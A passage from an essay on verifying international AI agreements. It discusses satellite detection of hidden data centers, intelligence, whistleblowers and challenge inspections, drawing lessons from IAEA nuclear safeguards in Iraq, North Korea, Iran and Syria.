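Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They trace how the clues fade below that size, assuming that nobody is trying to hide the site:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centers worldwide at or above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
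| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The data center counts come from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, who thought they had probably missed some sites, especially in China. Koopmanschap and Barten think sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable and expect detection to become much harder below that. If a state is hiding its sites, they don't think a Verifier can rule out even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a cluster of 100,000 would be hard to conceal.

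The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. In his test, it found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. But the largest of those four drew only 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides little evidence about a 6-megawatt site. Cooling towers start to make economic sense somewhere between 5 and 10 megawatts, so sites in that range may or may not have them. Intelligence agencies, with sharper images and more analysts, may already do better than Clymer's program. However, the study did not test the program against a government trying to fool it.

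Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to fail before the rest of enforcement because it depends most on the size of the sites. Inspectors can monitor a known chip just as well whether the threshold is 100,000 chips or 100, but a lower threshold means searchers have to find smaller buildings that are harder to tell apart from others. The argument seems right, and it means the choice of threshold largely determines how much a search can contribute.

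Proposed treaties differ enormously on that choice. The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and, as Koopmanschap and Barten report it, require monitoring from just 16 H100s upward. Proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre would ban runs only above 10^27 operations, a limit a thousand times higher. If an H100 sustains about 40% of its peak speed, the time needed to reach each limit is roughly:

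| Hidden cluster | 10^24 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 80 years |
| 5,000 H100s | 6 days | 16 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 9 to 10 months |

Under the higher limit, a state would need about 100,000 chips to finish a forbidden run within a year, and it would have to hide either one very large site or a network of smaller ones. A search is well suited to finding these, at least until better algorithms make smaller runs equally dangerous. Under the draft treaty's limit, a state wouldn't need distributed training, because one site with 1,000 chips and the cooling equipment of a hospital could complete a forbidden run in a month. 16 H100s use only about as much electricity as 16 American homes, so the Verifier would have to learn about them from chip records or from someone who knew where they were.

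## The case for combining intelligence with inspections

Even a data center built inside a mountain needs people to dig the tunnel, install the servers and replace the chips that fail. Some of them may talk, and most leave behind messages, invoices or delivery notes. Intelligence agencies can collect this evidence without the other state's permission. It rarely proves much alone, but it can raise enough suspicion about a particular building to justify an inspection, and an inspector who gets inside can usually determine whether the building is full of AI chips.

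Harack and colleagues argue that regulating AI would require both intelligence and inspections. A spy service may learn a great deal about a rival's AI program, then lose its access when the rival tightens security, and two rivals are unlikely to learn equally much about each other. Inspectors are more dependable, but there are too few of them to check millions of chips repeatedly. In a challenge inspection, the Verifier names the site it wants to visit, so it can use intelligence to choose where to send inspectors. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could abuse this right by naming places it wants to see for other reasons, so an agreement would have to limit it.

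Baker and colleagues treat inspections for hidden clusters as a supplement to other checks, because other methods have to identify the suspect sites first. They propose that the Verifier respond to a suspicion in steps. If an informant reported that 600 AI servers, holding 4,800 chips, went to an army depot, the Verifier would first ask for an explanation. If the answer was poor, it would concentrate its interviews, satellites and inspectors on the depot, and then ask for more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the Prover switch off its declared clusters during the investigation. This would discourage the Prover from stalling, though a hidden cluster could keep running.

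### What people and paperwork can reveal

Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about an undeclared cluster, including construction and maintenance workers, guards, suppliers, the officials who ordered the project, the finance and legal staff who processed it, and the researchers who used it. These people know different things. An electrician can give the address without knowing what the chips are for, while a researcher may know what model is training but not where.

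An AI project can involve many people. The published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. A secret project would use fewer people. AI agents are also reducing the number of researchers and programmers that any project needs, but they are less able to replace data center technicians.

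Many of the Prover's employees would be afraid to contact a foreign government. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the Prover regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the Verifier has secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a long conversation would not expose an informant. Employees would read the parts of the Prover's declaration that concern their own work and tell the Verifier whether those parts are accurate. A purchasing clerk who has never heard of a secret site might still notice that the declaration lists fewer servers than she ordered.

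The Verifier could also offer informants money or asylum. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) cites a case in which three whistleblowers shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. But those whistleblowers had the support of the US government, while someone who reports a treaty violation may be informing on their own government.

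Intercepted communications can connect facts that look innocent separately. One message might be about a shipment of servers to a warehouse, and another might be a request to the local grid operator for ten more megawatts at the same warehouse. Frequent hardware failures would also produce regular fault reports and orders for spare parts. If a state used distributed training, heavy data traffic between two supposed warehouses would be suspicious even if nobody could decrypt it. To avoid interception, a careful state would use couriers and its own buried cables, though these would be slower and less convenient.

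Supplier records help because a data center needs more than chips. For example, a company that sells industrial chillers knows where its engineers went to install them. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs data for AI hardware imports that exceed what a region's declared data centers need, and having banks flag unusual purchases. A state could respond by paying through shell companies and using old or domestically made chips. Records held abroad are therefore most useful against a state that still depends on foreign suppliers.

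Harack and colleagues are doubtful about relying on whistleblowers and interviews. The Prover chooses who works on a secret project, so it can pick loyal staff and keep everyone else from learning about it. It can also threaten employees or their families, and no inspector can establish that it hasn't. Interviews have the same weakness, because the people who know about the violation may not be on the list of interviewees. Harack and colleagues expect whistleblower programs to work in fairly open settings such as academic research, but not in armed forces or secret government projects, where a state would probably hide its chips.

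Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three separate approaches, each of which might in principle verify an agreement, though they say it is unclear how effective any of them is. Harack and colleagues' doubts apply most to programs that need the Prover's cooperation and less to espionage, since a spy service can look for sources the Prover didn't select.

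### Adding weak methods together

Wasil and colleagues compare a set of imperfect methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another. Suppose that a Verifier has five independent methods and that each has a 30% chance of finding a hidden site. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

*1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%*

This works only if the methods are independent. If the state builds on a military base and staffs the site with carefully vetted soldiers, it might defeat whistleblowers, interviews and supplier records at once. The two remaining methods would then have a combined 51% chance of detecting the site.

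Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of the five methods wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, a Verifier that investigates every flag will get about 49 false alarms per 1,000 innocent sites examined. Waiting until two methods agree would cut the false alarms to about one, but the chance of catching a real site would fall from 83% to 47%. With inspections, the Verifier can act on a flag from a single method, because a false alarm does little harm when somebody can go and check the site.

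The chance of detection doesn't have to be close to 100% to discourage cheating. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost to the state of getting caught and *G* its gain from getting away with it, cheating doesn't pay when:

*p × C > (1 − p) × G*

With an 83% chance of detection, this condition holds unless the gain is at least about five times the penalty. At 30%, it holds only if the penalty is more than 2.3 times the gain. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured how often any of the methods would find a hidden data center. The condition also assumes that the state is caught before it has its gain and that other governments then impose the penalty. A government that expected a secret AI system to give it a decisive military advantage might accept a very high risk of being caught.

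### How nuclear safeguards dealt with hidden sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has the longest experience of combining these methods. Its routine work is material accounting. Plant operators report what they hold, receive and ship, and inspectors check the reports by counting, weighing and sampling:

*unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

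The IAEA judges the result against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. This method works less well at large plants. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1% error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. This is partly why the IAEA also uses cameras and seals.

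Accounting at declared plants also can't detect material that a state never declared. Through the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret enrichment program, partly at Tuwaitha, a research complex that the inspectors were visiting. The program had been running for about nine years when Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere.

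An Iraqi defector then described the enrichment equipment to American officials, and US satellites spotted Iraqi crews moving large pieces of it. In June 1991, inspectors following this intelligence reached a base at Fallujah, where guards fired over their heads as they photographed trucks driving away with the equipment. Iraq admitted to the program within two weeks. In September the inspectors found documents showing that Iraq had also been designing a bomb. Before the inspections, intelligence alone had done badly. American planners began the war with two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later identified more than twenty.

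The IAEA already had the right to request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it couldn't force a country to let inspectors in. In 1993 it asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea that American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal increased suspicion, but the IAEA still didn't know how much plutonium North Korea had made.

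In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers in states that choose to accept it. These states must declare far more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already there. They can also take samples at other places to check for undeclared work, though the protocol doesn't let them go anywhere at any time.

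Iran had not yet accepted the Additional Protocol in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed a secret nuclear plant at Natanz that Iran had been building for perhaps two years. Analysts in Washington used commercial satellite images to identify it as an enrichment plant, and inspectors who visited in February 2003 saw about 160 finished centrifuges and underground halls meant for some 50,000. Iran argued that it didn't have to report the plant until six months before nuclear material arrived. An AI agreement could leave a similar gap if it required states to declare data centers only once the chips were running.

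Inspectors learned more from swabs taken at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, than from the visit itself. Iran delayed full access for months and renovated the building, but samples taken afterward still contained particles of enriched uranium, and Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. Its centrifuge program had begun in 1985, 18 years earlier.

Intelligence agencies found Iran's other enrichment plant, Fordow, under a mountain near Qom. The United States, Britain and France had been gathering evidence on it before Iran reported it to the IAEA in September 2009, apparently because Iran had learned that they knew about it. Iran said construction began in 2007, but satellite images showed earlier work at the site. Inspectors arrived that October, confirmed that the plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges and found that Iran had not yet installed any.

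In all three countries, the first lead to a hidden site either came from outside the IAEA's routine inspections or required foreign intelligence to follow up. Baker and colleagues likewise observe that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. The inspectors turned allegations into evidence that other governments could accept. Still, these cases include only sites that were found, and nobody knows how many others there were.

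### From uranium to chips

Inspectors found traces of uranium at Iran's Kalaye Electric site even after it had been renovated. Chips leave no such traces, so if a state empties a hidden data center before inspectors arrive, they may find racks, cables and cooling equipment but no residue showing which chips ran there. Chips are also easier to hide in ordinary trade. Centrifuge parts are suspicious almost anywhere, but data center chips are a common commercial product, and Nvidia shipped an estimated 3.76 million of them in 2023.

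Other differences make inspectors' work easier for AI than for nuclear material. Chips come from fewer factories than nuclear material does, and large clusters need far more power than a small enrichment plant. A modern centrifuge plant can produce a bomb's worth of uranium a year on less than one megawatt, while 5,000 H100s need about six megawatts.

A Verifier could also tolerate a larger percentage error in its chip accounts than the IAEA can in its nuclear accounts. The IAEA safeguards more than 200,000 significant quantities of nuclear material, while 20 million H100-equivalents would make only 4,000 clusters of 5,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of tracking chips, because much of the nuclear material is in spent fuel, which inspectors can count as whole assemblies. The 8-kilogram figure for plutonium is also stable, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the number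 of chips that matters.

Speed may be a bigger problem. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would take nine or ten months to exceed the highest proposed training limit, so monthly checks could be enough. But 5,000 H100s would exceed the lowest limit in six days, so the Verifier would have to find the site during construction. Past nuclear secrets lasted between two and 18 years, which suggests that this would be difficult.

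Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. She attributes much of the agency's success to comparing three streams of information: what states report, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news, trade data and tips from governments about other states. Krawec rates three tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
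|---|---|---|
| Open-source database | A searchable collection of news, research and hardware shipping data | High |
| Voluntary reports | Extra disclosures by AI developers | Medium |
| Physical inventory listing | A confidential list of the hardware in each data center | Low |

These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, and the easier tools would generally be less useful against a determined cheat, though that is only probable. Independent researchers could build the database without any government's consent, but a competent secret program would try to stay out of the news. An inventory would give inspectors something to check, but it needs an authority that can compel companies to supply it. Krawec also recommends three information streams for AI: open sources, voluntary disclosures, and third-party measurements or inspections. She doesn't include government intelligence,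 and the cases of Iraq and Fordow suggest that this is a serious omission.

### Using intelligence without losing the source

A government that knows about a hidden site may keep quiet, because if it names the building, the other state may work out which official talked or which cable it tapped. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the "disclosure dilemma", and Harack and colleagues cite it as a reason intelligence about a violation may be of little political use.

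Syria shows how much damage the dilemma can do. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007 after its intelligence service concluded that it was a secret nuclear reactor. The United States did not give the IAEA its evidence until April 2008. By the time inspectors arrived in June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors still found uranium particles, but inspectors looking for undeclared AI compute would probably find nothing after a similar delay.

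Carnegie and Carson found in a 2019 study that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it improved its protection of secrets. An AI inspectorate could build similar trust, although that would take years. A Verifier can also find a second, less sensitive reason for its request, as when commercial satellite images confirmed the purpose of Natanz. Or the agreement could allow each side a fixed number of challenge inspections a year without giving reasons. If the Verifier used some of them on sites it didn't suspect, the Prover would find it harder to tell which request was based on a spy's information.

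States without strong intelligence services would have to trust other countries' intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest that these states could rely on the rivalry between the great powers, since the United States and China would each want to catch the other cheating. That may reassure a third country about violations that either power wants to expose, but it offers less protection against those that both prefer to overlook.

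### Inspecting without exposing military secrets

An inspector who enters a military base to look for chips will also see things unrelated to chips. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the access that would prove a state's compliance also makes the state more vulnerable. Saddam Hussein's fear of inspectors had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

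Even states that want inspections have backed away from unlimited ones. While negotiating the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States proposed inspections of any suspect site, then dropped the idea, partly because its own agencies and defense contractors didn't want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. The Chemical Weapons Convention does allow challenge inspections anywhere in a member's territory, but no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years. After inspectors arrive in the country, the host can take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. In that time, it could truck out several thousand chips unless someone was watching the exits.

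Harack and colleagues reply that an ordinary data center is much less sensitive than a missile base. Inspectors walking through it would see the layout, hardware and cabling they came to check. Nuclear inspectors have also protected secrets by covering equipment or measuring it only from outside. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI hardware away from weapons and other sensitive equipment so that inspectors need not go near them. This would help a state prove its compliance, but a state that wanted to cheat could put its chips in the building it has the best excuse to close to inspectors.

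Harack and colleagues propose a way to monitor the chips of armed forces that won't reveal where those chips are. Both sides would inspect a small data center built into a standard shipping container, then seal it and fit it with sensors that detect tampering. The Prover could then move the container anywhere. The container would keep reporting to the Verifier through a network that hid its position, and if contact stopped for too long, the Prover would have to bring it back for inspection.

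Harack and colleagues call the idea speculative. Opening a container to replace a broken chip would require another inspection, and the container's sensors might reveal its location. For example, a Verifier could set off a small earthquake and record when each container's sensors detected it.

Such containers would help with chip accounting, because the Verifier would know how many chips they held, but they would make site searches harder. If a satellite found an unlisted cluster on a military base, the Prover could say that it consisted of approved containers, and the Verifier couldn't check that claim against a map. The Prover could prove it by having each container at the site answer a coded challenge, but that would reveal where those containers were. An agreement might therefore cap the number of containers and require the Prover to identify any that were at a suspicious site found by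 the Verifier. The Prover could then move those containers elsewhere, and inspectors could examine any hardware that had not answered the challenge.
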